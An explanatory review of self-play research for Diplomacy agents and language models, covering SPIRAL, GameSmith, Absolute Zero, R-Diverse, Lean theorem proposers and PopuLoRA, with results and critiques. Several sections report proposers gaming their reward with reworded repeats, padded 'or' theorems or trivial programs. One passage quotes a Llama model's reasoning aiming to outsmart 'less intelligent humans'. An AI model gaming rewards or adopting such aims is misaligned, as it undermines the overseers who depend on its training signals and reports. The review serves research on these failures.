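Bakhtin and colleagues organised a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. Players knew that an agent was taking part, but not which player it was.

Four agents took part. Two were versions of Diplodocus, one trained with a wider range of weights ("Low") and one kept closer to human play ("High"). The third, BRBot, learned a best response to the imitation policy, so all its training partners were models of people. The fourth was DORA. Each agent played 50 games, and the researchers also tested all four in games with a varied population of other programs.

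| Agent | Average score with people | Average score with other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-Low came third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The standard errors on the scores in games with people are three or four points, so the tournament shows that Diplodocus played at expert level, but not that it was better than the best people or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much too large to be due to chance.

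BRBot trailed by more in the games with other programs, where the standard error is about one point. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had overfitted to the imitation policy, which blunders more than real people do. But five of the eight programs in those games used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have made them easier for Diplodocus to predict.

Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

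Diplodocus found new ideas even though it stayed close to human play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes games in which Diplodocus built up Germany, traditionally an army power, as a naval power. A human player later used some of the agent's ideas in their games.

### Cicero adds conversation

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game with negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. Self-play, again with a penalty for departing from human play, trained the networks that evaluate positions and propose orders. A language model learned to write to other players from 12.9 million messages that people had sent during 40,408 online games.

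Self-play included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Instead, the imitation policy predicted the orders of all seven players jointly. People who have talked often coordinate their orders, so a policy trained on those orders picks up some of the effects of their conversations. In a real game, Cicero used the conversation and each player's interests to predict what that player would do. It then chose its own orders and wrote messages to fit them.

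Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy, so the result doesn't show that Cicero was unusually good at negotiating. Cicero also considered messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not plan how a promise might affect an alliance several turns later.

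### Language models on the Diplomacy board

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a general language model can learn no-press Diplomacy from far less game data than Cicero needed. The model reads a description of the board and writes an order for one unit at a time. To train it, Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games, then used the search with the human-play penalty to estimate which orders were good.

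When neither used search, the model averaged 23.0% in a population of programs and Cicero averaged 20.8%. The researchers estimated that the model had used 1.5% as much data as Cicero. Against six DipNets, the model's score rose from 9.9% before this training to 29.4% after it. The trained version scored only 0.8% when it had to write all its orders at once.

The training data came from DipNet, which imitates people, and from a search that used DipNet as its model of human play, so the result does not show that language models can do without human games. It also does not show that self-play works better for them, since Xu and colleagues name self-play as a next step. They did not test the model with people, and Cicero played without messages, so it could not use its language model.

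Prompts can also change play considerably. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, language models with no special training negotiate and play the full game. One small model, Mistral-Small, first told its units to stay where they were in 58.9% of orders, which fell to 40.8% after two rewrites of the instructions. A fair test of training should therefore start from a well-prompted model.

*We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports benefits outside Diplomacy. Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on thousands of rounds of the game. The model improved by more than 10% on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle, and also did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy's explanation is that all these tasks require keeping track of a changing situation. Testing whether the other players mattered would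 require comparing this model with one trained for just as long on a task without other players.

### Finding the right equilibrium, or understanding people

Perhaps self-play can supply all the strategy, and human games are needed only to show which equilibrium people are playing. DORA's results fit this view. It beat the best players in two-player games, where there was nobody to cooperate with, but failed when it had to fit in with other players' expectations. Diplodocus, which learned by a similar method but with human play as an anchor, scored twice as much as DORA with people. If this is the whole explanation, a small sample of human play might be enough, just as half an hour of human driving made Cornelisse and colleagues' cars more compatible with traffic.

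But people may not be playing any equilibrium. A person who rejects an offer of $10 out of $100 gives up money, and a Diplomacy player may retaliate for an attack even when peace would serve them better. One of the experts noticed that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. On this view, predicting people is a separate ability that self-play can't teach, because copies of a reward-maximising policy have no incentive to hold grudges.

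The drift during training also suggests that human data has to do more than give self-play a good starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent from a human starting point, with no penalty for departing from human play. Its moves became less human as training went on, and it averaged only 15% in the games with other programs. Without the penalty, self-play moved away from the human equilibrium, if there was one.

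Training against a model of people isn't enough either. BRBot's training partners all imitated people, yet it did worse than Diplodocus in games with other programs and probably in games with people. Self-play let Diplodocus practice against players that were both humanlike and strong, which the imitation policy could not provide.

The results suggest that human games did more than select an equilibrium. Diplodocus seems to have learned about people in general, but not how to read a particular person. One expert found that when a neighbour declined Diplodocus-High's preferred alliance, it often kept proposing it instead of looking for another. Diplodocus-High still finished first, so no-press Diplomacy may not require much understanding of individuals. The full game probably requires more, especially if negotiations last longer than the five minutes Cicero had.

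## Language models trained on two-player games

Training on Diplomacy seemed to help one language model with other tasks, but it was unclear whether the improvement depended on having other players. Researchers have studied this question more closely with much simpler games. In the best-known experiment, self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game raised one model's average score on reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Some other models gained much less, and part of the improvement probably comes from skills the models already had.

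### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model play both sides of three games. One was Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, queen and king. Each player puts in a chip, receives one card and can then bet, call or fold. Another was a negotiation game in which players trade resources, such as wheat and wood, that each values differently.

On every turn, the model receives a description of the game and its role, writes out its reasoning and then gives a move. Only the result of the game is scored, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote, including the reasoning, more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

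The seats are not equally good, however. By the end of training, the player who moved first won 62% of self-play games, so part of each result reflects the seat and not the play. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a separate running average of the reward, $b_{G,p}$, for each game $G$ and role $p$. After a game with reward $R_p$, it calculates

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

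Training then uses $A_{G,p}$ in place of the raw reward. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.95, so each result moves the average a twentieth of the way toward that result. If the first player wins 62% of games and none are drawn, the averages settle near 0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. A win then counts as about 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. A single average for both players would stay near zero and change almost nothing, because their rewards always add up to zero.

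Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters a turn to almost none, leaving only the move, and its average score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the updates. When a player wins mainly because of its seat, training reinforces all of its reasoning, good or bad. These errors cancel out over many games, but each update uses only 128 samples, so they can change the model a lot before they do. If the model starts giving only moves, training has no reasoning left to reinforce. After the collapse, the updates shrank to nearly zero, so the model kept giving only moves.

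The collapse doesn't always happen. When Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the separate averages from a similar method in *MARSHAL*, most scores fell but the model kept playing. It had already learned to reason before the games began, which may have made it more stable.

### Scores outside the games

Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. Six test mathematics, one tests graduate-level science and one covers many subjects. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

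| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

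The result for Qwen3-4B-Base was consistent across three random seeds. Doubling the number of games the model imitated did not raise its score above 39.7%. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the score to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

After self-play, the model also did better at harder versions of the same games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board and Kuhn poker with five cards. It won 36% of these games on average, compared with 18% after imitation and 11% before training.

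To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the methods used in 290 winning poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because few mathematics problems call for it. The model used similar methods in poker and mathematics, but these counts don't show that it learned them from poker.

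### A fixed opponent did worse

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against two fixed language models. The last column is the average over the same eight benchmarks.

| Opponent in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| The model itself | 43.4% |

The learner trained against Gemini had a win rate of 0% after 16 training steps, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. Its benchmark scores improved at first and then levelled off. Throughout training, the self-play learner won 51–52% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner trained against Gemini had found ways to exploit it, while self-play kept presenting a new challenge.

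A win rate near 50% against a recent copy doesn't show progress, because a policy that had stopped learning would get the same result. Games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a related model that the self-play learner had not trained with, are better evidence. After training on all three games, the learner won 59.5% of its matches across six games, up from 18.7%.

A rising win rate against Gemini is not clear evidence of exploitation either, since real improvement would look the same. Nor had the games become too easy. If a learner wins a share $p$ of its games and training subtracts its average reward, the variance of what remains is

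$$4p(1-p).$$

This measure is 0 when the learner always loses and 1 when it wins half the time. At a 62.5% win rate it is still 0.94, so by this measure the games were almost as informative as even matches. Difficulty can explain the slow start but not the later plateau. A more likely reason for the plateau is that an unchanging opponent keeps steering games into the same few situations, as Patwa suggested for the scripted player in Big 2.

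Yuan and colleagues found something similar with fixed expert programs. An agent that learned tic-tac-toe from an expert scored 88 when moving first, compared with 75 for one that learned from self-play. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, the self-play agent scored 31 and the expert-trained agent scored 20. An agent that learned Kuhn poker from an expert scored zero at every other game, perhaps because it no longer produced valid moves in them.

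Both studies support self-play over training against a single unchanging opponent. Neither tested a varied population, an opponent that also learns, or a league like AlphaStar's, so they don't show that self-play is generally better than training with other agents. In Ananda Kumar's card-game study, regular practice against a mixture of fixed outsiders seemed to help agents against new opponents.

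### Weak, equal and strong opponents

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, varied the strength of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's opponent in six games, including Connect Four, Nim and liar's dice. The model played 1,000 games of each against a random player, itself, or a search program at one of six strengths. It won 57% of games against the random player, 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest.

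Their method, SCO-PAL, then works in three steps:

1. For each move $a$ in position $s$, calculate the share of games with that move that the player went on to win, $N_{\text{win}}(s,a)/N_{\text{all}}(s,a)$.
2. Train the model to imitate moves that won more than half the time.
3. Train it further to prefer those moves to the less successful ones.

Training the model on games against itself gave the best results. Its average win rate against four test opponents rose from 32.2% to 50.1%, and its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 28.4% to 54.8%. It still won only 10.6% of games against the strongest search program, so it was competitive with other language models but not a strong player overall.

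All the games took place before training began, so the model in effect played a fixed opponent of exactly equal strength. The advantage therefore came from the even match, which produced the widest variety of moves and a balance of good and bad ones, rather than from an improving opponent. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the process with earlier versions of the model as opponents, results improved at first but declined slightly in the third round.

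The researchers also duplicated moves from games against the weakest search program until there were as many as from self-play, which made the results worse. But duplicates add no new situations, so this doesn't show how more games against that program would have affected the results. Strong players were also useful as examples to imitate. A model that first imitated the weakest search program and then trained by self-play won 2.4 percentage points more often against the strongest one.

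The training transferred little beyond games. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score rose from 70.54% to 70.65%. On three unfamiliar games against a random player, its average rose from 65% to 73%, mostly because it improved at the prisoner's dilemma, but it did worse in a blind auction.

### New skills or existing ones?

Training can improve a base model merely by getting it to use what it already knows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an extreme case in which rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

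The Qwen model may have seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on Qwen but not on Llama, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, whose base version Liu and colleagues used. Memorisation may not be the only cause. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of an OLMo model learned from the same responses and random rewards, but their results differed.

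Several of SPIRAL's comparisons bear on this:

- **Fixed opponents.** The model played the same poker game without gaining on average, so not just any training on Kuhn poker produces the improvement. But the run against Gemini did raise the score on questions from many subjects from 47.2% to 55.5%, close to the 57.7% from self-play. Its losses were in mathematics.
- **Imitation.** It produced 5.7 of the 10.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, so familiarity with the games and the answer format could explain about half the gain.
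- **Other models.** Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8 points from self-play and only 1.2 from imitation. Memorisation by Qwen can't explain that.
- **A random player.** Training against one failed completely, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that noisy rewards are not enough. However, a blog post about the method, also called *SPIRAL*, explains that the model had to make valid moves for a whole game to earn any reward. It may have failed at that before the quality of the reward mattered.

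A cleaner control would keep the self-play games and decide the winner by a coin toss. Liu and colleagues did not report one.

Other results suggest that self-play mostly brought out existing skills. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so it was probably failing to give valid moves. At Pig, a dice game, it won 0.2% of games against Gemini, while a model with ordinary instruction training won 97.6%. Across all six games, the instruction-trained model averaged 57.6%, close to the self-play model's 59.5%.

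The gains from games also overlapped with those from mathematics. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average to 46.0%. Self-play followed by mathematics gave 46.5%, and the reverse order gave 47.9%. If the games had taught something separate, the combined gain should have been larger. The blog post describes reinforcement learning as a way to discover reasoning "already latent in pretrained models". That makes SPIRAL very different from AlphaZero, which started from random play. Self-play still brought out more of this reasoning than imitation or training against a fixed opponent did.

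### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A player can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no use in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore added a reward for the reasoning itself. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general methods, such as comparing cases, than for facts about the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The learning signal becomes

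$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi,$$

where $A_{\text{game}}$ is SPIRAL's signal. If a win has a signal of 1, general reasoning that develops well raises it to 1.2, while a game-specific win with deteriorating reasoning gets −0.2. The formula has an odd effect on losses. With ψ at 0, a loss with fully general reasoning keeps its whole penalty of −1, while a loss with purely game-specific reasoning gets no penalty at all.

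Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 50% to 60% on AMC-23, a set of 40 easier ones. Its score on a programming test rose by about 10 points to 77.9%.

Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's published code with the same settings, and this version scored 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model. That is a partial failure to replicate, but the drop amounts to two questions, and the same run gained 18 points on another mathematics benchmark. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per training run, while Liu and colleagues used about 200 on faster chips, so the repeated version may have had too little training.

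This also affects the case for Stratagem. Its average over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks works out at 43.3%, slightly below the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL. The extra reward helped in a small direct comparison, but nobody has shown that it helps with SPIRAL's full training.

### Generating more games

SPIRAL's three games are a narrow basis for general reasoning, and writing more by hand is slow. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new games before training began, unlike methods in which the learner writes its own problems during training. One model describes a new game and another programs it. Fixed code handles the rewards and hidden information, so a mistake in the new rules can't corrupt them. A model from a different family then programs the same description independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever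 produce different winners. This process produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three, they have 336 variants.

With so many variants, SPIRAL's running averages have too few results to work with. GameSmith instead estimates the expected reward, $b$, from two sources:

$$b = \frac{n\bar{y} + \kappa m}{n+\kappa}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of $n$ other results for the same game and seat in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction based on the game's rules and size. The constant κ was 4. If the other results are three wins and one loss, $\bar{y}$ is 0.5, and if $m$ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3. GameSmith also subtracts an estimate of how good each position is.

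Each model first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then trained by self-play. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks. The last column shows the effect of imitating Qwen3-32B on an equal amount of logic, tracking and mathematics problems, without games or self-play.

| Model | Before | SPIRAL's games: imitation | Then self-play | GameSmith's games: imitation | Then self-play | Other problems |
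|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 61.8% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. Self-play then added only 0.2 to 1.9 points with SPIRAL's games and method, and 0.3 to 2.8 with GameSmith's version. This suggests that imitation and self-play largely produce the same gains. The results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, who started self-play from models that had not first imitated a teacher. Yuan and colleagues also measured a modest rise, from 60.7% to 63.8% on seven benchmarks, when they applied SPIRAL to a Qwen model that could already reason.

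Games were not the best training material for every model. For Mistral-Nemo, training on problems with known answers worked better than training on SPIRAL's games by 5.8 points, and the games did not help at all. Games, however, do not require known answers.

The written reasoning was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it from the teacher's games and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8%, far below where it had started. The lack of written reasoning may also be why SCO-PAL, which learns from pairs of positions and moves, improved play much more than it improved MMLU scores.

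The number of different games mattered more than the number of times the teacher played them. With the amount of data held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 59.1% after imitating play from 4 families of games and 63.5% after imitating play from 23. Beyond about 1,000 recorded games, more data from the same families made almost no difference. Overcooked policies also benefited from practice in many kitchens, but Li and colleagues measured the language model's gains during imitation, so their result is evidence for varied games and not for self-play.

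## Language models that set each other problems

GameSmith wrote all its games before training began, so they could not get harder as the model improved. In another approach, one policy, the proposer, writes new problems throughout training for a second policy, the solver. A single language model can play both roles. The proposer gets more reward when a problem is difficult for the solver, which should keep the problems at the right level, much as an equally strong opponent does in a board game. In practice, proposers have often found other ways to get the reward.

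Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because the two sides do different jobs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2017 work by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, in which one agent set goals for another in navigation and control tasks.

### Absolute Zero: Python checks the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to a language model that writes short Python programs. Each problem has a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver receives part of this and has to work out the rest:

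- **Deduction:** find the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that gives a certain output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

For the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a short description. The solver gets the description and half the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the other half, so the solver can't just list the answers it has seen.

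Python rejects a program if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Python also supplies the correct answer, so the model can learn from a problem it could not reliably solve.

The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

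The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The proposer also gets −1 if its problem fails Python's checks.

The formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. As in SPIRAL's games, results are most informative when the solver succeeds about half the time.

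### One problem, from proposal to update

In one abduction problem from Absolute Zero, a program takes a list of numbers and a target. It keeps a running total of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier total. Python ran the program on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver had to find an input that would also give 1.

It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so the attempt failed. After three more failures, it tried the list 2, −1, 1, again with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third is 1 more than the second, so the program returns the second total, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right output counts as correct.

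If the solver made eight separate attempts like this and two succeeded, the proposer would earn 0.75. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem. If abduction proposals had averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, this one would count as (0.75 − 0.4)/0.3, or about 1.2. The update would make the model more likely to write such problems and to reason as it did in the two successful attempts.

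The problem then goes into a store of past problems. The proposer's later prompts include a few examples from this store and an instruction to write something different.

### Results and the proposer's contribution

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, although training included no human-written mathematics problems. The table gives the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average.

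| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The best earlier 7B model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. Absolute Zero did slightly better without such a collection, though it started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. As with SPIRAL, the Llama model gained much less than the Qwen models. Training the Llama model on human-selected mathematics problems gave a slightly better score, 20.5.

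Most of the improvement came from practising on problems with checked answers, and only a small part came from training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B for problems but trained it only to solve them, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Removing the examples of past problems from the prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8.

The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for people to keep overseeing such training, even if they no longer write the problems.

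### Problems that only look varied

A proposer can keep changing the wording of its problems without changing what the solver has to do. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this in R-Zero, a 2025 method in which two copies of a model take turns training as proposer and solver. R-Zero has no program to check answers to its mathematics problems, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half the solver's answers match the most common one, and a penalty when problems within a batch have similar wording.

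The proposer satisfied this rule while repeating itself. It asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, then asked the same question twice more in other words. It also asked how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that no neighbours match, and later set a similar puzzle with 20 houses and ten colours. With $n$ houses and $k$ colours, the answer is always

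$$k(k-1)^{n-1},$$

because the first house can be any colour and each later house any colour except its neighbour's. A solver that has learned the formula gains little from another version of the question.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's training. Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base also declined after an early peak, but kept more of its improvement.

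R-Diverse has another language model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compares the programs instead of the wording. It also penalises the proposer for writing questions that resemble those from any earlier round, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training. Keeping the old questions has a similar purpose to keeping past versions of the agents in AlphaStar's league.

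With these changes, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the old questions and the penalty for resembling earlier rounds, and it reached 50.5 without the comparison by program. GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions to be duplicates at the end, although it was instructed to be strict. R-Diverse ran for only five rounds, so the method could still plateau later.

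### Longer runs and useless difficulty

Bailey and colleagues applied a related method to formal mathematics for about 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one, and the solver tried to prove both.

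At first, the proposer's reward depended only on how hard its theorems were for the solver. After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer had begun writing long statements with many alternatives joined by "or". Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of this kind, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. These long statements gave the solver more problems it could sometimes solve, but practising on them did little to help it prove the original theorems.

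The remedy was a third role, the guide. This is a frozen copy of the starting model, with a little extra training to give scores in the right format. It scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The first factor is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it is 0 for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. A difficult but irrelevant theorem now gets a low reward because its guide score is low. For example, if the solver proves a theorem in one of eight attempts, the first factor is 0.875, and multiplying it by a guide score of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.0875.

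With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as long as the originals and the solver proved more of them. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate that the method would eventually prove 67.1% of theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, since the estimate varied by 1.1 points when they refitted the curve to different parts of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run.

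Giving the proposer an unproved theorem to work towards mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and these targets, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems, whose estimated limit was about 7 points below the full method's. The targets came from a collection based largely on human-written problems, and people had refined the guide's instructions after looking for flaws in the theorems it approved. Self-play therefore depended heavily on outside information to stay useful.

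An untrained proposer avoided the strange theorems but soon ran out of useful ones, because the solver learned to prove the kind it wrote. Training with this proposer still worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Absolute Zero, where training the proposer had a small effect. Its shorter runs may have ended before a shortage of useful problems became a serious limit.

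The solver can also cause training to stall. One common training method quickly made the solver's answers almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it has nothing to learn from. The solver's answers stayed varied under another method, which trained it only on successful proofs of problems it got right no more than half the time.

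### PopuLoRA: four proposers and four solvers

When the same model proposes and solves problems, it may settle for easy ones. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) compared Absolute Zero with a population of separate proposers and solvers. Their comparison is the most direct test of whether a language model learns more from other agents than from itself.

All the agents used the same frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change. The comparison run had a single adapter for both roles, while the population had four proposers and four solvers. Training lasted 200 steps:

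1. Match each proposer with a solver, using ratings to favour fairly even matches, much like AlphaStar's prioritised choice of opponents.
2. The proposers write Python problems of Absolute Zero's three types, and their matched solvers attempt each valid problem eight times.
3. Update every adapter from its own rewards.
4. Every ten steps, replace the lowest-rated proposer and solver with altered copies or mixtures of higher-rated ones.

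For a problem $p$, the proposer's reward is

$$R_{\text{proposer}}(p)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the problem fails Python's checks,}\\ 0 & \text{if } \rho=0,\\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the matched solver's attempts that succeed. This is the same as Absolute Zero's reward, except that the attempts now come from a separately trained solver.

The single model soon solved nearly all of its own problems. Its programs became shorter and simpler, and by step 100 it had written one that only multiplied a number by three. In the population, the solvers' success rates rose and fell as proposers found harder problems and solvers caught up. The programs grew more complex and varied, and answers reached about 1,000 tokens, compared with 250 for the single model.

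The reward gives a proposer a reason to write simple programs. If a program passes Python's checks with probability $q$, the average reward, provided the solver succeeds at least sometimes, is

$$q(1-\rho)-(1-q).$$

A trivial program that always runs and that the solver always gets right earns a reward of 0. A harder program that the solver gets right half the time earns −0.1 on average if it passes the checks 60% of the time, and it beats the trivial program only if it passes more than two-thirds of the time. But this incentive also applies in the population, so it doesn't explain why separate proposers kept writing harder programs.

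Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate solver, because a network that doesn't solve its own problems can't learn to write only those it finds easy. Another possible explanation is that each adapter has only one job to learn. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that the two jobs might interfere in a single model.

### Checking PopuLoRA's result

In the main results, the population averaged 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3 for the single model. It averaged 38.2 in mathematics, compared with 34.1 for the single model.

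The researchers matched computation per adapter, so each of the eight adapters received 200 updates, the same number as the single model, and the population received 1,600 in total. The population also made eight times as many attempts at writing and solving problems. Because the adapters shared one base model, training the population took only 80 hours, compared with 61 hours for the single model on the same eight-GPU machine.

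Each member of the population therefore benefited from the training of seven others, through the problems it received and the replacement of weak members. A fairer comparison would have given the single model as much total computation as the population, perhaps as eight separate runs with the weakest replaced. Training the single model for longer might not have helped once its problems had become trivial.

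The mathematics results also don't quite fit together. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population did better on every mathematics test, and give scores for five of the seven:

| Test | Single model | Population |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| AMC 23 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 | 59.4 | 69.8 |
| Minerva | 19.1 | 27.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.3 | 33.9 |
| Average in mathematics | 34.1 | 38.2 |

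If the averages cover all seven tests, the single model's scores add up to 238.7 and the population's to 267.4. Subtracting the five known scores leaves 88.7 for the single model and 85.0 for the population on AIME 25 and GSM8K combined. The single model must then have scored higher on at least one of those two tests.

The paper's appendix gives different scores again, in which the single model is ahead on AIME 24 and GSM8K and the population's lead in mathematics is 2.3 points instead of 4.1. The appendix also includes a run with one proposer and one solver. The scores below are averages over all the adapters in each run.

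| | Single model | One of each | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| Seven mathematics tests | 37.1 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| All ten tests | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| All except LiveCodeBench | 45.2 | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| Adapter updates | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |

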